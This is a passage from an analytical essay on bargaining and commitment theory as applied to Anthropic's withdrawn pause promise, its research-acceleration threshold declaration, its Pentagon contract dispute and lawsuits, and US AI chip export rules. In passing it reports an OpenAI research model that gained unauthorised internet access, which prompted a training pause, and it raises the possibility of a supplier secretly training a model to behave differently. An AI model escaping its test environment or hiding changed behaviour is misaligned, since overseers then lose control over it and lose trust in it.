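Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company thinks its model has probably crossed a threshold. Declaring this would force a pause that costs $5 billion. If the company says nothing, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will later prove it should have declared, which would cost it $20 billion in lost business and trust. The expected cost of silence is $2 billion, so the company stays silent. It would declare only if the chance of exposure were above 25%. If crossing the threshold instead required $1 billion of extra security and reporting, the company would declare. A harsher rule can therefore leave the public knowing less about how dangerous the models are.

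Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company while bringing little public benefit. He doesn't think the pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he was one of the people involved, and an outsider has no way to check.

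Uncertain tests strengthen this incentive. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping novices build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a grey zone, where a company can defend either answer.

When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it took precautions that weren't too burdensome. By February 2026, it found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating entry-level research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was much less burdensome than a pause. Nobody knows whether the company would have been as cautious about a threshold that required it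 to stop training, because it withdrew that requirement two weeks later.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky argues that the old policy was badly designed and that people misunderstood its purpose. In his account, such policies were meant to push companies to work on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks, and getting one company to pause alone was never a core aim. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it was binding itself.

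He also thinks a lone pause would backfire in the political climate of early 2026. Anthropic would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. Anthropic would also lose influence, since an offer to stop a race is most persuasive when it comes from whoever is winning. He doesn't rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he doubts anyone could describe them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

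He replies that waiting until Anthropic actually needed the escape clause would have been worse, because other companies would have learned that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. A more cynical reason to act early is that a promise is easier to withdraw while breaking it is still hypothetical. Anthropic's leaders already saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, so they could foresee that the gain from reversing would grow.

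Habryka calls the change a meaningful breach of a promise. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and he cites a written exchange with Evan Hubinger, one of its senior researchers. When he asked about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push forward the state of AI capabilities, employees disputed that any such promise existed and told him to hold the company to its published thresholds instead. He concedes that the text always allowed Anthropic to revise the policy, but says employees often dismissed or insulted people who predicted that it would. He had also told them that the company could not achieve security against state-backed hackers.

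Another commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* doubted that Karnofsky had been consistent, citing his 2024 primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment. Someone can favour commitments to delay without hoping for a single company to pause alone, but a reader of the primer could reasonably expect a company to keep such a commitment.

Karnofsky and Habryka largely agree on the facts, including that the promise was unrealistic. They disagree about whether the formal text or what employees told people should count as the commitment. In bargaining theory, a commitment is what others have reason to expect, and by that standard the assurances of many employees outweighed a footnote. If Habryka's account is right, Anthropic also benefited from those expectations, which helped it answer criticism of its work on more powerful models, and it kept that benefit after it withdrew the promise.

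In their GovAI analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund take a more mixed view. They call version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far. They note the loss of trust, but also that such frameworks have led to laws, which a company can't withdraw.

### The threshold Anthropic did declare

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. This was the first big test of the policy without a promise to pause.

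The threshold had changed since February, when Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic later clarified that this meant the pace of AI progress rather than researchers' productivity. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective computing power grows 9 times. At double the pace, it would grow 81 times in a year. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

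In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version, responded on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. The measure is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2 with confidence. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

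METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious problem for any threshold meant to influence rivals, because they would need evidence to verify it, and that evidence could also help them race.

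METR had reviewed another part of the August report in October. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its sale of shares that the threshold had been met. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models, how much acceleration or when, and he found no separate announcement on the company's policy page. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

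The declaration partly supports Karnofsky's argument. Less than nine months after Anthropic removed the pause, it made the kind of admission that he said the old policy had discouraged. METR's findings and the legal duty to inform investors may also have contributed. Because the consequences were now much milder, the admission showed less about what Anthropic was prepared to give up.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log and monitor its critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, test its models systematically for misalignment and publish the results, subject to outside review. None of these measures requires it to stop, though the competitor commitments might. Those commitments apply to highly capable models, and Anthropic had declared the threshold met without naming such a model. Read literally, they might not apply at all if the threshold was met by the expected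 pace of progress. Zinner reports that the company was still evaluating what the declaration implied.

Under version 2.2, dramatic acceleration required safeguards that Karnofsky thought could take years of pausing to achieve. If Anthropic had kept that version and made the same declaration, it would have faced either a very long pause or an embarrassing retreat. It might have avoided both by not making the declaration.

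### Pauses that no threshold required

Anthropic did slow down three weeks later. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones and that it wants other companies to slow down too.

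The 14-day wait matters more as development speeds up. It would lengthen the development cycle by about 8% if each model took 180 days to produce a successor, but would double it if each took 14 days. A rival that didn't adopt the same rule would therefore gain most when progress was fastest, which is also when the danger from self-improving AI would be greatest.

Few people had reason to expect this restraint. In June, Anthropic had asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz read its October filing closely and concluded that Anthropic would give outside evaluators a place inside the company regardless of what others did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices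 for safety (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The six-week delay suggests that he was too pessimistic about what Anthropic would do alone, although the old promise might have required a much longer one.

On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement against Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself. Anthropic announced a delay twelve days later, which may have been partly a response to such audience costs, but the company might also have been planning it for some time.

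Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A delay that investors reward is weaker evidence that the company would accept one that hurt it. The rise doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, since investors may have expected something worse or reacted to something else in the announcement.

OpenAI had already paused twice without a published threshold forcing it to. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second pause, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. When training resumed, the company cut off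 its frontier training runs from the live internet. It also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

An escape from a test environment is easier to recognise than a doubling in the pace of research, which may be why OpenAI acted on it quickly. But an incident can only start a pause after something has gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's thresholds were supposed to work before that. OpenAI also had a specific fault to fix, so it could judge when to resume.

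Anthropic cannot point to such a fault. It alone will decide in January whether its safety and security have improved enough, and it has a strong commercial reason to decide that they have. A rival would learn more from the delay if Anthropic published, before training began, what it had wanted to improve and what it had achieved.

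## When both sides commit to incompatible terms: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same week of February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of Claude, though nobody was demanding that it drop its promise to pause. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had already announced terms for every AI contract. Each side therefore waited for the other to give way, and the talks ended in an impasse. Economists have studied how this can happen even when both sides would prefer a deal.

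### Not knowing what retreat will cost

In the house sale, both sides knew the size of the buyer's forfeit. People who bargain in public often don't know how much backing down would hurt them, because that depends on how voters, staff or customers react. In a 1982 model of this by the economist Vincent Crawford, two bargainers state their demands at the same time, and each learns only afterwards, and privately, how much backing down would hurt it. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each side must either stick to its demand or accept what the other has offered. If both stick, both get nothing.

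*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) studies a version in which each side's loss from retreating becomes public after both make their demands, as tends to happen in political disputes. The two sides divide a gain of 1. With probability q, a bargainer would lose more than the whole gain by retreating, so it keeps to its demand. Otherwise, it would lose nothing by retreating.

Suppose q, the chance that a bargainer is stuck with its demand, is 0.3, and the other side demands half. A bargainer who also demands half gets 0.5. One who demands nearly everything has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of being stuck while the other side is free to retreat, which yields nearly 1, and a 9% chance that both are stuck and get nothing. In the remaining 70% of cases, it can retreat and accept half. Demanding nearly everything is therefore worth about 0.56 on average, so an even split is not stable.

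Dutta proves that when q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. If q were 0.6, the same gamble would be worth only 0.44, so both sides could settle for half. Even then, in other equilibria they risk getting nothing.

### When both sides try for everything

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion in 2008. As Dutta explains, they assumed that an attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability, whatever the bargainer demands. Under that assumption, both sides demand everything. A side that fails to commit must give way to one that succeeds. If both fail, they bargain in the ordinary way, which we take here to mean an even split.

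The table shows each side's expected share if an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, with the row player's share first.

| | Other side tries to commit | Other side doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| **Tries to commit** | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| **Doesn't try** | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 |

If both sides try to commit, both succeed 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and get nothing. Each side has a 16% chance of being the only one to succeed, in which case it takes everything. In the remaining 4% of cases both fail and get half each. Each side's expected share is therefore 0.18 (0.16 + 0.02), compared with 0.50 if neither had tried. But trying is better whatever the other side does, because it raises a side's expected share from 0.10 to 0.18 if the other side tries and from 0.50 to 0.90 if it doesn't.

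Committing to demand only half wouldn't help, because it never brings a side more than making no commitment. When both sides try to commit, each does worse as commitments become more reliable. Each side's expected share is (1 − q²)/2, where q is the probability that an attempt succeeds. That share is 0.375 if attempts succeed half the time and about 0.05 if they succeed 95% of the time.

### Demands that harden the other side

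The fixed probability is the weak point of this model, since conceding a little is surely easier than conceding everything. In Dutta (2023), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the penalty for conceding grows with the amount conceded. A very high demand can then backfire, because it leaves the opponent so little that they do better by refusing.

Suppose a seller has publicly demanded half of a gain worth 1 and incurs a penalty equal to any shortfall. If the buyer demands 60%, she gives way, because her share of 0.4 minus a penalty of 0.1 still leaves her with 0.3. If he demands 80%, she holds out, because the penalty of 0.3 would exceed her share of 0.2. The most he can get is just under 75% if she expects nothing from holding out. If she expects to get 0.2 by bargaining later, his limit falls to 65%.

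In some equilibria of this model, both sides start with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds until they agree. A short deadline makes that harder.

Each side also wants to commit early, perhaps before it knows what the other could accept, because whoever commits second must either give way or accept an impasse. Writers on conflict between AI systems call this a commitment race. Both sides may rush into commitments they would have rejected after a little more thought.

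People may be less greedy than these models assume. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide €12. A proposer made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the responder refused it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could commit beforehand to a minimum, in theory the responder should have demanded €10, but most demanded about half. When both could commit at the same time, the demands were even closer to half, and by the late rounds almost every pair reached a deal.

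Unlike these participants, a company and a government arguing over who decides how soldiers use an AI model have no obvious fair split to aim for, and both have audiences they could disappoint.

### Two limits and a deadline

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened, mostly from undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance with these limits in place, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

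That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From 4 December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract. The same month, Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February.

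Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's capabilities, but said many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

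Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to their military work. Trump and Hegseth both allowed up to six months for a transition. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

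### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, he made two designations under separate laws, which is why two courts heard the dispute. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. By the end of September, the courts had reached opposite results.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Suspends the president's order, the ban on contractors and one designation |
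| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | District court, California | Rules that the measures it suspended in March were unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond the law on supply chain risks. She also found that the law gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from another company.

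The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the judgment of military officials. In April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, it found that Hegseth had complied with both the Constitution and the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

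The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is no longer in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

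### The government's case and the company's

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile party. He also said Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. By his account, the company had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. An Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a particular operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

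NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

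Two of the three appeals judges shared the worry about unpredictable technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Gregory Katsas, saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

Anthropic set its terms partly because it believed Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be. It also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it appeared to. It said it had never objected to particular military operations.

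Anthropic has the stronger case on the technical claims. No one challenged its evidence that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government retreated from its claim about backdoors. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Any supplier, including OpenAI, could still train a future model to behave differently in secret, and testing before deployment might miss this.

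The Pentagon's argument about control is stronger. A commander can't wait for a supplier to approve an urgent operation, and a military that found the limits unacceptable had good reason to find another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But the need for control supports ending the contract much better than it supports telling a company that makes office software for the Pentagon to stop using Claude in its own customer service.

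### Who committed first

Anthropic had its limits in place almost two years before the ultimatum. But it had just agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, so the Pentagon had some reason to think it would drop these two as well. The Pentagon's demand in autumn 2025 was private, so officials could have abandoned it without much embarrassment.

In January, both sides made it harder for themselves to back down. Hegseth's order covered every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. The order worked like the board's instruction to pay at most $16,000 for a house, except that Hegseth had written it himself and could change it. Amodei's essay and interview made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to give way.

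Crawford's model fits this dispute better than a commitment race, because each side had known the other's demand for months and neither rushed to bind itself before learning it. Neither side could be sure how much the other would lose by retreating, and each seems to have hoped that the other's loss would be smaller than it was.

Hegseth also demanded that Anthropic give up both limits entirely. Anthropic said that doing so would erode its founding purpose, so his terms left it little room to concede gracefully. A narrower demand, such as a definition of mass surveillance that officials could apply without asking Anthropic, might have been harder to refuse.

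A deal seems to have been possible. On the morning of 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." If he meant it, the two sides' failure to agree was an impasse in the economists' sense.

### What each side had without a deal

The Pentagon could buy from other suppliers, and OpenAI's announcement showed that at least one was ready. But replacing Claude took time. Hegseth allowed six months, and Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during that period. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, so some of the people who built the alternatives objected to how the government was treating their competitor.

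Without the threats, refusing would have cost Anthropic at most a $200 million agreement spread over two years. The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Instead, Hegseth made refusal far more expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

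How much this threat should have moved Anthropic depended partly on whether the courts would let the wider ban stand. Suppose the ban would cost the company $3 billion if it stood, and Anthropic saw a 20% chance of that. (Both figures are invented.) Its expected loss from refusing would be $600 million plus the $200 million agreement, so it would refuse if giving way would cost it more than $800 million. If the ban were certain to stand, that threshold would rise to $3.2 billion. A company with access to independent courts can therefore keep a commitment that it might otherwise have to abandon.

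The appeals ruling increases what the next company stands to lose by refusing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the decision when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. If the ruling stands, a supplier that publishes limits on military use will have a harder time convincing the Pentagon that it would rather be excluded than give up those limits.

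The threat also lacked an assurance that complying would avert the punishment, which Schelling and Myerson thought essential. In court, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. The government made this argument months later, so it doesn't show what Hegseth would have done at the time. But a company that expected the government to reason this way would have had less to gain by accepting the terms.

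Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile, since he proposed to treat Anthropic either as too dangerous to use or as so essential that the government could compel it to supply Claude. Lin cited this inconsistency as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage. Compelling supply under the Defense Production Act might have been the better threat, because it would have left Anthropic no choice. A company loses much less trust by obeying a legal order than by agreeing to drop its own rule, so compulsion could have given the Pentagon what it wanted without requiring Anthropic to back down in public.

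Anthropic's bargaining position improved in April, when it announced Mythos, a model with unusual strengths in cybersecurity. Amodei held talks with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. The government badly wanted Mythos, and other suppliers perhaps couldn't match it, so the alternatives to Anthropic looked less attractive.

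### Whether publicity helped Anthropic

Anthropic's public stand did not make the Pentagon give way. Hegseth responded with one of his own, writing that the Pentagon's position "has never wavered and will never waver" and that his decision was final. Michael's email five days later suggests the Pentagon was more flexible in private. Lin thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic.

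The Pentagon also complained about the publicity. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic had used the talks for its own public relations and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He gave this as one reason a manageable business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat.

The same words then helped Anthropic in court, because the US Constitution protects public criticism of the government. Lin ruled that officials would not have imposed the penalties if Anthropic had refused their terms without criticizing them publicly. The limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and nobody had suggested that Anthropic was a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence.

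The timing doesn't settle this question. The penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal, but that was also the deadline Hegseth had set two days before the refusal. Michael's memo is better evidence for Anthropic because it cites the company's statements to the press as a reason. Even so, the appeals court found no constitutional violation in the designation it reviewed, so a company can't count on publicity to protect it.

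In a private message to staff on 27 February, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. *The Information* published the message on 4 March, the same day Michael wrote that a deal was close. It is unclear why the talks then failed, but the leak probably hurt them.

Publicity probably helped Anthropic keep its limits, but it also made it harder to keep the Pentagon as a customer. The company could argue that keeping its limits mattered more. A company that wanted the contract above all would have done better to refuse quietly and leave Hegseth a way to back down.

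### Why these limits survived the week

Anthropic withdrew one prominent promise and defended another in the same few days, a difference that is hard to explain by general honesty or weakness. The promises differed in how much Anthropic would lose by keeping them and in how visible a breach would be.

Keeping the promise to pause could have stopped Anthropic's main business for years while its rivals continued. By keeping the military limits, the company risked one agreement and, if the threats held up, a few billion dollars of revenue. It could survive losing that revenue and had a good chance of saving much of it in court.

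The military limits were also easy to understand. Everyone would know whether Anthropic had signed a contract allowing all lawful uses by Friday afternoon, whereas it was harder to tell whether a model had crossed a research threshold. Anthropic also changed its scaling policy before it had to act on its promise to pause, and could present the change as a considered revision. Dropping the military limits three days after an ultimatum would have looked like surrender and might have encouraged the government to make more demands.

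A lone refusal also achieved more than a lone pause, at least by Anthropic's own reasoning. Anthropic thought a pause would do little good if other developers continued. But part of its objection to the Pentagon's terms was that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that objection would still apply if the Pentagon turned to OpenAI.

Finally, Anthropic had already given up the restrictions it cared about less. It had kept the remaining two through months of negotiation, so it is not surprising that it still kept them after one more meeting.

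Unlike Anthropic's high score on the White House commitments, the refusal shows that the company would accept a real loss to keep a promise, at least for these two limits and a loss of roughly this size. It provides little evidence about other promises, or about what Anthropic would do if it stood to lose the whole company.

The refusal also can't show how well the limits worked while the Pentagon was using Claude. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. It also couldn't see what the military asked the model to do, so it would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak or an investigation.

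### Pressure from outside the negotiation

On 12 June, three and a half months after the ultimatum, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in *Lawfare*. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Earlier in June, the president had issued an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their top models. The order described the arrangement as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

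The June withdrawal may have been unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. It still matters to any company thinking of refusing a government demand, because Lin's injunction covered only the February and March measures, and officials who lose one source of leverage in court may have others.

Using such a power to influence companies has the weakness that Schelling saw in the Marshall Plan scheme. If officials don't announce what will trigger a withdrawal, companies can't tell how to avoid one. They may become cautious about everything, including lawful criticism, or conclude that caution won't protect them. If officials published a rule, companies would know what to avoid, but the rule would also limit what officials could do later.

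The lost revenue can exceed what a company stands to lose in the original negotiation. If the two models had been earning $20 million a day (an invented figure), 19 days without them would have cost Anthropic $380 million, nearly twice the full value of its Pentagon agreement.

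## Judging export rules on AI chips

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the unusual step of using export controls against Anthropic's models. Washington mostly uses these controls to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and it has announced, loosened or abandoned limits on those chips at least seven times since October 2022. Beijing, Nvidia and smugglers now have four years of evidence about how long an American limit lasts, whereas the Pentagon dispute was a single test of one refusal.

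A chip rule has a physical effect if it reduces the computing power China can get, even if everyone expects Washington to repeal the rule next year. It also works as a signal if it changes what others expect the United States to do, and therefore what they build, hoard or demand in return. The two effects can work against each other. For example, a three-month ban withholds few chips, but ending it may lead China to expect that future bans will be lifted too.

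| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips that were both powerful and fast to connect | Nvidia sold China equally powerful chips with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Dropped the connection test | Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
| January 2025 | Published worldwide limits, the AI Diffusion Rule | A new administration declined to enforce it |
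| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Nvidia's legal sales stopped and smuggling continued |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed the stronger H200, for a 25% cut | Chinese firms placed large orders and Beijing restricted them |
| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres that rent chips to Chinese firms | Suppliers and banks halted deals |

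### Limits and the chips built to fit them

Total processing performance (TPP) is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992. The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that, like the A100, reached 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second.

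Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but connected to other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. It then modified its next chip, the H100, in the same way to make the H800. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, but the chip was legal because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions. In September 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were clearly failing.

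BIS removed the connection test a month later. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and so did some chips above 2,400, depending on their computing power per square millimetre. On the same day, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS restricted two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, which made it harder for them to supply substitutes. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, or 1.3% below the lower limit. The H20 had fast memory, which the rule didn't restrict and which matters a great deal for running a trained model.

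These chips sold well. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain, counted more than a million legal shipments of accelerators made for China by early 2025, including some from AMD and Intel. The research group Epoch AI estimates that China-specific chips made up about 15% of Nvidia's sales when it could legally export them.

Nvidia designed a chip to the limit of each rule, but the second rule set a better limit. The H800, designed under the first rule, kept nearly everything that made the H100 valuable. The H20, designed under the second, had only 15% of the H100's TPP, so a million H20s had the combined TPP of about 150,000 H100s.

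### The rule that nobody enforced

BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It extended licensing to most of the world and added a control on the weights of some advanced models. Most countries outside a small group of allies faced a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. Companies had until 15 May to comply, which left the next administration to decide whether to require compliance.

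In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS gave up enforcing the rule and promised a new one in its place. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes uncertainty since then about which parts of the old rule still reflected BIS's position. BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026.

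The rule fails the reversal test badly. The officials who issued it left office within days and could not be penalized for a reversal, and their successors lost little by dropping a policy they had never supported. Nobody had much reason to treat the rule as a commitment from the start.

But dropping it did some damage. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if it is located elsewhere. That requirement dates from November 2023. If exporters needed a reminder after two and a half years, the requirement had probably not been deterring all of them.

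### From banning the H20 to selling the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July officials promised to grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

Officials openly tied the reversal to trade talks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the administration had included the H20 in its deal with China over magnets, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the chip a negotiating tool. Lutnick also said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The *Financial Times* later reported that his remarks insulted senior Chinese officials and hardened their opposition to the H20.

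President Trump went further in December 2025 and approved sales of the H200 in return for a 25% share of the revenue. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) calls the H200 13 times as powerful as the H20, but it compares the H200's speed with sparsity, a shortcut that skips some calculations, to the H20's speed without it. Without sparsity, the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, or 6.7 times the H20's.

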